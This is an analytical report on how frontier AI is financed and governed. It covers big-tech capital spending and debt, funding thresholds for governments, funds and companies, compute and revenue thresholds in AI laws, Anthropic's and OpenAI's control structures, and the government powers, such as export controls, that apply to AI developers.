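Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, four of them took in $144.3 billion more cash from their operations than they spent on property and equipment, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same period a year later, the difference was $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

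In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion. It was Meta's first such shortfall since it listed in 2012. Only Microsoft had cash left over, about $18.6 billion. The other three can draw on their savings for a while, but if spending keeps rising faster than income, they will have to raise more outside money.

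Finance.ua reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, which can be shares or bonds, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's sale, which is more than three times the size of Anthropic's private sale. Suppliers are therefore no longer financing only young companies that lose money.

AI developers and other start-ups borrow much less. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* puts Anthropic's debt at $6.2 billion, about a twentieth of what it raised in November. Start-ups worldwide have a combined debt of more than $60 billion in 2026, according to Inc. Russia. But a developer that doesn't borrow may still depend on debt, because its cloud supplier may have borrowed to build the data centre the developer rents.

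Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some companies use AI data centres or chips as security for loans, so lenders can take them if the borrower stops paying. These loans are risky because chips lose value quickly. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, while a data-centre building may last forty. A company that borrows for ten years to buy chips could still be paying for them after they are obsolete. If several borrowers failed at once, lenders would have to sell large numbers of used chips when few companies wanted them.

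Debt brings more people into the funding of AI without making control of that funding any less concentrated. Banks, insurers and pension funds can all lend to data centres, so savers with no interest in AI may bear some of the losses but have no say in what gets built. Large companies with strong earnings can usually borrow more cheaply than smaller rivals, so debt may widen their lead.

Investors can still make expansion more expensive. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in combined market value, and Alphabet's shares fell about 13%. Lower share prices make selling new shares less attractive, which gives companies a stronger reason to borrow.

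## Which entities can afford frontier AI, and where should the threshold lie?

An entity can afford to build frontier AI alone if the money it can commit each year is at least the yearly cost, C. How much it can commit depends on what kind of entity it is:

- A government can commit its research budget times the share it can redirect.
- A sovereign wealth fund can commit its assets times the share it can spend in a year.
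- A company can commit the cash its business brings in, before it pays for compute, plus new money from investors and lenders.

The funding threshold is C. A reasonable starting value is $70 billion, roughly what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay in the year from October 2026. This includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates the cost of development, which is probably closer to $47 billion before salaries. A developer may also be able to stay near the frontier while spending less than Anthropic does, since SpaceXAI used about half as many chips at the end of 2025.

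Parker and colleagues at RAND set out a range of plausible futures for training AI models, focusing on who pays. They want to help governments and private funders judge when each way of funding AI is appropriate. That depends on whether models keep needing more chips and electricity, so it makes sense to try the test at several values of C.

### Who passes at $70 billion

No government would reach $70 billion by redirecting a tenth of its research budget. The United States would have to redirect 35%, and Japan's entire research budget would fall short.

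A $2 trillion fund that spends 3% of its assets a year would have $60 billion, which is below the threshold. Norway's fund is slightly larger and would have $63 billion, which is still too little on its own. It would meet the threshold if it combined its spending with that of any other fund among the ten largest, or if its mandate allowed it to spend all its yearly income on building AI.

MGX's $49 billion fund would cover about eight months. It also can't put all its money into one developer, because it had already invested in 14 companies by July, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

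The large technology companies easily meet the threshold. Their capital expenditure is a fair guide to what they can commit, since they have funded it with cash or debt.

Anthropic passes mainly because investors keep funding it. In 2025 its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion and its expenses other than compute were about $5.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so it had no sales revenue left to spend on compute. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. After other expenses, its revenue therefore covered about $8.3 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute. At that rate, revenue would cover $17 billion of compute a year, less than a quarter of C. But Anthropic raised about $213 billion from investors in 2026.

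Few other young companies can raise money on this scale. xAI's $20 billion round in January would not have met the threshold on its own, but xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $86 billion when it listed in June and does meet the threshold.

### Who enters at $10 billion and leaves at $200 billion

A threshold of $10 billion is a little more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, or roughly what one leading developer needed a year ago. C may soon reach a threshold of $200 billion. If it grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, it would rise from $70 billion to $200 billion in about nine months. If it only doubled each year, that would take about a year and a half.

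| Entity and source of money | Per year | $10 billion | $70 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, a tenth of its research budget | $20 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Chinese state at all levels, a tenth of its research budget | $20 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Japanese government, a tenth of its research budget | $7 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Norway's fund, 3% of assets | $63 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
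| China Investment Corporation, 3% of assets | $47 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Saudi Arabia's PIF, 3% of assets | $27 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Temasek, 3% of assets | $9.7 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| MGX, planned yearly spending | $10 billion | Just passes | Fails | Fails |
| Alphabet, capital expenditure | $195–205 billion | Passes | Passes | Borderline |
| Microsoft, capital expenditure | $170 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
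| Amazon, capital expenditure on its cloud | $143 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Meta, capital expenditure | $135–145 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SpaceX, capital expenditure | $88 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| OpenAI, money raised in 2026 | $143 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Anthropic, money raised in 2026 plus cash from its business | $230 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes for one year |

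If C is $10 billion, nine of the ten largest sovereign funds could pay for a frontier developer alone, but at $70 billion none could. Raising C to $200 billion also rules out most of the companies. The test overstates what companies can afford, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon also need their data centres for cloud customers and other products. Google DeepMind, for example, used about a third of Google's chips at the end of 2025, and a third of Alphabet's 2026 spending would be about $65 billion.

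Anthropic meets the $200 billion threshold but would find it hard to do so repeatedly. At its November valuation, it would have to sell about 13% of the company every year to raise that much. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance spend an average of about $25 billion each, so probably none of them reaches the middle threshold of $70 billion alone.

The results for governments change if they treat AI as an emergency. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. If the United States spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on Apollo, it would spend $256 billion, enough to pass at all three thresholds. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, which would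 pass at $70 billion but not at $200 billion.

China spends $585 billion on research, or 2.8% of its economy. An Apollo-sized share of its economy would be about $167 billion. The EU's governments could raise a similar sum if they acted together, but Japan could raise only $34 billion. In an emergency, the United States, China and a united EU could therefore each pay $70 billion for frontier AI, but most countries could not.

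For late 2026, the most defensible funding threshold is probably between $47 billion and $70 billion a year. The lower figure suits a state or fund that wants a frontier model but has no customers to serve. At that level, Norway's fund would qualify and China Investment Corporation would be almost exactly at the threshold. Both figures will soon be out of date, so it would be better to define the threshold as what the lowest-spending frontier developer spends in a year.

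### What money does not buy

An entity that passes the test still has to find someone with chips to sell or rent. At the price OpenAI agreed with Oracle, $70 billion would rent about 5.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year. A newcomer that had to build this capacity would need about $290 billion upfront, more than four times C. It would also have to wait behind existing customers' orders.

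Money can't quickly produce more electricity either. The Gulf states have energy as well as capital, which gives them an advantage that their research budgets don't show.

Skilled staff are also scarce. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. At that rate, signing bonuses for 100 researchers would total $10 billion. A rich newcomer could afford this, but it would mostly be hiring people away from existing developers, who could raise their own offers.

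Finally, a foreign fund with enough money may still be unable to buy the advanced AI chips it wants, because the United States restricts their export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. For HUMAIN, that was about 6% of the 600,000 chips it plans to use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could make a country's access to the newest chips depend on its participation in a regulatory scheme.

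People disagree about how much these restrictions achieve. Another Lawfare article, which opposes export controls on AI models, argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap between the United States and China. It claims that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen are now at or near the frontier, at a fraction of the cost. But Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese developers have built good models with fewer chips, and they might have done more without the controls.

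### Why it gets cheaper to copy an existing capability

The cost of leading has been rising, but the cost of matching something a leading model could already do has been falling. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, models what this means for governments that want to keep a dangerous capability away from certain actors:

1. A leading developer shows that the capability is possible.
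2. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it.
3. Each actor compares this cost with what the capability is worth to it, and more actors find it worth having as the cost falls.
4. The gap widens between the number who want the capability and the number the authorities are willing to tolerate.
5. Enforcement becomes more expensive and may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain.

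Export controls and limits on cloud access can become less effective even if nobody changes the policy. They raise the cost of acquiring a capability, but they mainly affect actors who were close to deciding it was worth the price.

Suppose a capability costs $10 billion to reproduce and the cost halves every eight months, in line with the central estimate for algorithmic progress. An actor willing to pay $2.5 billion has to wait two halvings, or 16 months. If export controls double the cost, the actor has to wait one more halving, or eight months. In general, multiplying the cost by k adds log<sub>2</sub>(k) halvings to the wait, so even a tenfold increase would add only about 27 months.

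Sytsma recommends using the time to develop defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. He also favours enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, because the authorities could otherwise lack the money or staff to monitor everyone.

His test also differs from the funding test because it concerns motive rather than money. Norway's fund could easily afford a $2.5 billion model but might not want one, and a criminal group might want one without having the money. An actor has to pass both tests to be a realistic developer.

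Making an AI model free does not make everyone equally able to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) represents open-weight release by setting the time needed to obtain the AI model to zero, but in one version actors still take different amounts of time to put it to use. Compute, expertise, language and licensing can all preserve inequality. The paper's analysis leaves out competition for scarce inputs such as chips, so it may understate the advantage of actors who already have them.

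### What legal thresholds measure

Laws use thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which developers face more scrutiny if a measured quantity, such as training compute, exceeds a fixed value. It explains that lawmakers have to compromise between what they care about, such as the risk of serious harm, and what they can measure.

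The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to identify frontier developers, then gives more duties to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also combine compute with a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay for compliance, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

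California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. That figure was an indirect measure of capability, and it would also have exempted developers with little money.

All these lines are far below the funding threshold. The table estimates the cost of one training run at each level, assuming that a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, does useful work 40% of the time and rents for $2 an hour. It includes the lowest and highest compute thresholds from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which set such thresholds.

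| Training compute | Cost of one run | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | $14,000 | Lowest proposed line for licensing or monitoring |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $1.4 million | Lowest proposed ban |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $14 million | EU AI Act |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $140 million | California |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | $1.4 billion | Highest proposed ban |

Reaching California's threshold costs about $140 million, one five-hundredth of $70 billion, so the state's law could cover many companies that could never afford to lead the field. The compute thresholds in the proposed bans also differ by a factor of a thousand, because the bans' supporters disagree about how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to build.

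### Whom the lines catch and miss

A compute threshold covers large models that turn out to be harmless and misses small models that are unusually capable. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, estimated from the model size and amount of data in its technical report. That is a third of the EU threshold, although DeepSeek rated the model as comparable to GPT-4o. The European Commission can partly make up for this by designating models below the threshold if they are capable enough.

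A revenue threshold misses developers that build powerful models before they sell much. Business Standard's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was only about $380 million in 2024. If California's law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the duties reserved for large developers, even though it was one of the leading AI companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, could have stayed below the threshold for longer, since it said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

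California reduces this problem by giving every developer above the compute threshold some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Developers that also exceed the revenue threshold have additional duties. Using both measures keeps the law from applying to a supermarket chain that has billions in revenue but trains no frontier models.

### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as above the frontier in March 2025. A few months later, Berg and Ho compared their proposed project with the largest known training run, which used about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above the EU's threshold and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. It projects that these counts will grow faster each year, which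 could overwhelm regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer exceptional.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that compute thresholds impose little burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. The burden of a fixed threshold will grow as more companies cross it. But 81 models could come from fewer than 81 developers, since one company can release several.

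*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that better model designs and training methods will make any fixed compute threshold outdated, so it argues that regulators should be able to revise the number quickly, as the European Commission can without a new law. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defends compute thresholds more modestly, as a first filter to identify which models need closer evaluation.

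Regulators with the power to revise a threshold also have to decide which way to move it. If California wants to keep covering models with the same abilities, and the compute needed for those abilities halves every eight months, the threshold should fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after two years. To keep covering only the leading developers, whose largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, it should instead rise to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is 128 times higher than the first figure.

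A threshold based on training cost would allow more compute as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, a model trained three years from now could use about 2.2 times as much compute without exceeding a $100 million threshold. A revenue threshold would cover more developers as the AI industry grows, regardless of how their models change.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, so regulators don't have to guess from its compute or its developer's revenue. But developers can't fully evaluate a model until they have trained it, whereas they can estimate its compute beforehand. A regulator that wants to act before a dangerous model exists therefore still needs a compute threshold, even an imperfect one.

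## Does paying for an AI company bring control of it?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote on who sits on its board. Zinner cites Anthropic's final prospectus, which puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the November 2026 listing. Investors get control of a company only if they bargain for it, and the largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI have ended up with cloud contracts and access to models rather than board seats.

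### What an investor can ask for

An investor can gain influence in several ways:

- Votes let shareholders elect directors and approve or reject major changes, such as a merger.
- A board seat gives the investor's nominee a say in strategy and in who runs the company, although directors owe their legal duties to the company, not to whoever chose them.
- A veto lets an investor block particular decisions. Under an earlier charter, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61% of its directors or the one director whom investors elected for certain decisions, which a secret agreement listed, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.
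- Information rights let an investor see accounts, plans or board papers. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, who could attend meetings but not vote.
- An investor that pays in stages can hold back later payments. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October.

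Withholding money gives investors the most influence over a company when it is short of cash. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its listing has since added about $117 billion. No single investor could now put much pressure on Anthropic by refusing to invest more.

### Who controls Anthropic

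Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and financial investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
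| F (one share) | The seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few special matters |

The founders' share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders hold it through Founder LLC, where each has one vote, so any four of them can decide how to use it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control the general vote by himself.

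Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven founders agree, they cast about 61% of the general vote, though they own roughly a tenth of the company.

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its board. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a board committee.

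The founders helped select the first trustees, so much depends on how independent those trustees are in practice. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The table shows who makes the main decisions and who else can stop them:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else can block it |
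|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust | One of the four seats needs an additional approval |
| Electing three directors | The founders | Nobody |
| Shareholder proposals | The founders | Nobody |
| Appointing trustees | The existing trustees | Nobody |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Nobody, but the trust can replace four directors |
| Abolishing the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Any one founder |

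The trust's majority can also be weaker than it looks. In early October 2026 one of its four board seats was empty, loops found, so the trust and the shareholders had elected three directors each. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. The trust could regain its majority by filling the seat.

It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave that decision to the board.

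Investors had more power over Anthropic before it listed. Holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, on their own. A large enough majority of investors could also abolish the trust, a provision that Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call a "kill switch". The required majority was to rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Now the founders' votes decide who fills the third shareholder seat, and nobody can abolish the trust without every founder's consent. The investors who bought shares in November therefore got less control than earlier investors had, even though they put record sums into Anthropic.

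The founders will eventually lose their special share. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the share back after a further 450 days and pays nothing for it. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority of the board. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Class A holders could replace their directors only gradually, because the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms.

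### Founder control at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has a simpler form of control over Meta. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one, so he has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. He can elect the whole board and defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports.

Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives Meta as an example of what can happen when shareholders have too few votes to overrule a company's leaders. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Shareholders with more votes might have forced an earlier change, though many of them may have cared more about Meta's profits.

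Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg, because they have to agree among themselves and can't elect most of the board. But Zuckerberg would lose votes if he sold enough of his shares, while Anthropic's founders could sell most of their ordinary shares and keep their 50.1%.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic is one too. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose.

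The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft owned about 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, but can't appoint any directors. Both stakes are probably smaller now because OpenAI has since sold many new shares, but the foundation's right to choose the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

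The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general. Normally, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule that decision to stop a release.

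Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to act as an outside check. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker it was hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends company board meetings without a vote.

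Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes mainly from their contracts. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In April 2026 the companies loosened the partnership further by making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through rival clouds.

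*OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. OpenAI said at the time that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company, and it has since delayed the listing. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't tell whether a listing would change the foundation's rights.

### How supply contracts give leverage

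A supplier can have more practical power over a developer than a shareholder. If a developer stops paying rent on a data centre and the contract allows it, the owner can cut off the computing capacity and halt a training run the same day. A shareholder with 15% of the votes would have to persuade other shareholders to elect new directors, who might then dismiss the managers.

Zinner reports that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. If Anthropic switched from AMD to another chipmaker, for example, it could lose the rest of AMD's promised investment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

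Leverage over an AI company can depend little on who owns it. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and did not buy shares in the private sale, but it can end their large computing contract with three months' notice.

Exclusive contracts give a supplier leverage because the developer can't rent computing power from anyone else. Microsoft had this leverage while it was OpenAI's only cloud provider, and lost most of it once OpenAI could rent from Oracle and others. Anthropic rents from several rival companies, so each has less power over it. The developer has leverage too, because a cloud company that has built data centres for one customer would lose a lot of money if that customer left.

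The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The cloud companies had obtained shares and some rights to revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be the exclusive provider. They also required the developers to spend much of the invested money on the cloud companies' services.

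FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it expensive for developers to change cloud provider and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They identified possible harms to competition but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so the regulator closed its merger inquiry. That seems right, since Microsoft could affect what OpenAI did but could not choose its directors. The same month, in its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic.

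### Protection from investors, or from everyone?

People who favour these structures argue that ordinary shareholders would make safety decisions worse, because delaying a model costs money straight away while the public gets most of the benefit of avoiding an accident.

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis draws a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer, and founders with most of the votes could stop shareholders from punishing them for it.

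Critics reply that the same protection also shields the people in charge when they are wrong. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objects in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that Anthropic's structure leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". A Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to its shareholders on its public purpose only every two years, and doesn't have to publish the report. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance, but in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. People who own no shares can't bring such a case.

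Fried and Reiter argue that people with the power to override investors can also harm the mission they are supposed to protect. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territory. They conclude that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI, but a similar problem could arise if a safety board's decision drove researchers to a less careful competitor.

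The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Oversight would then depend less on what founders write into a charter, although the committee's independence would still depend on who appointed its members.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and it did not answer to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

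Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale at risk. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had all the legal power they needed, but it did not help them once the staff were ready to move to Microsoft, which could pay them and supply the chips. Microsoft could therefore help reverse the directors' decision without holding any votes. This is evidence against relying on share classes alone to protect safety decisions. It should also only partly reassure those who want more accountability, because the employees and investors who held the board to account had money at stake.

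However, the case is a poor test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Still, directors can't judge safety well if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. In 2026, former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

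A similar dispute at Anthropic might go differently. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects could, and the founders couldn't use their 50.1% to block that decision. However, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth about $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, so many would lose a lot of money if a safety decision hurt the share price.

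The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's founders would have a legal way to abolish the trust. All the founders would have to agree, so any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees.

Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software. In June it released Fable 5, a related model with extra safeguards, to the public. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed on the delay, and that Anthropic had felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. The trust has not yet faced the harder case, in which the founders want to release a model because a competitor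 is ahead and the directors elected by the trust want to wait.

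## Can a government govern AI companies that it does not pay for?

A government can stop an AI company from selling a model even if it has never given the company any money. The United States did so in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer. Few other governments could have done the same. A government's power over an AI company depends on what the company needs from it, such as customers, chips, land or electricity, and on whether its courts have jurisdiction over the company's staff and offices.

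### Powers that need no ownership

| Power | Who holds it | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties and fines | Any state with a market worth selling to | Companies that sell there | A company can leave the market |
| Export controls | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, for chips and the machines that make them | Foreign developers | Domestic developers can still buy chips |
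| Procurement | Any state, but mainly large buyers | Companies that supply the government or its contractors | Some companies can do without the sales |
| Investigations | States that can demand documents | Companies with staff or assets in the country | They are slow |
| Emergency production powers | States with chip factories, data centres or developers | Domestic manufacturers | They suit goods better than research |
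| Land and electricity | National and local governments | Owners of data centres | The owners can build elsewhere |

China comes closest to licensing, because developers there have to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. The EU and California let developers release a model without prior approval and penalise those who break the rules. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in 13 minutes. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $12 billion.

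The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can send a company a binding request for information with a deadline, and fine the company for ignoring it or giving misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself and, as a last resort, make the company withdraw it from the EU. A binding request saves the Commission work because the company has to gather the evidence, but the Commission's staff need to know what to ask for.

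Export controls mainly restrict foreign buyers, and they don't stop an American developer from buying as many chips as it can afford. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology. The Netherlands decides where ASML can sell the machines that print the most advanced chips. The White House called export controls and security screening essential tools for protecting American AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

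Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) explains. A developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate government model may change the one it sells to everyone to meet these conditions.

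The main American emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's. The government could use it to get chips for a public AI project before other buyers. It is much less clear that the president could use it to make a developer retrain a model. Dario Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude, but it used procurement law instead.

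Local governments often have the most direct control over data centres, since they grant or refuse planning permission. Meta gave up plans for a very large data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde in 2022 after political opposition, but has since built elsewhere. In the United States, the federal government is promoting data centres while many towns oppose them. One of Trump's July 2025 orders speeds up their construction, while local opposition has come from supporters of both parties (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

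### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order was an export control and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were American.

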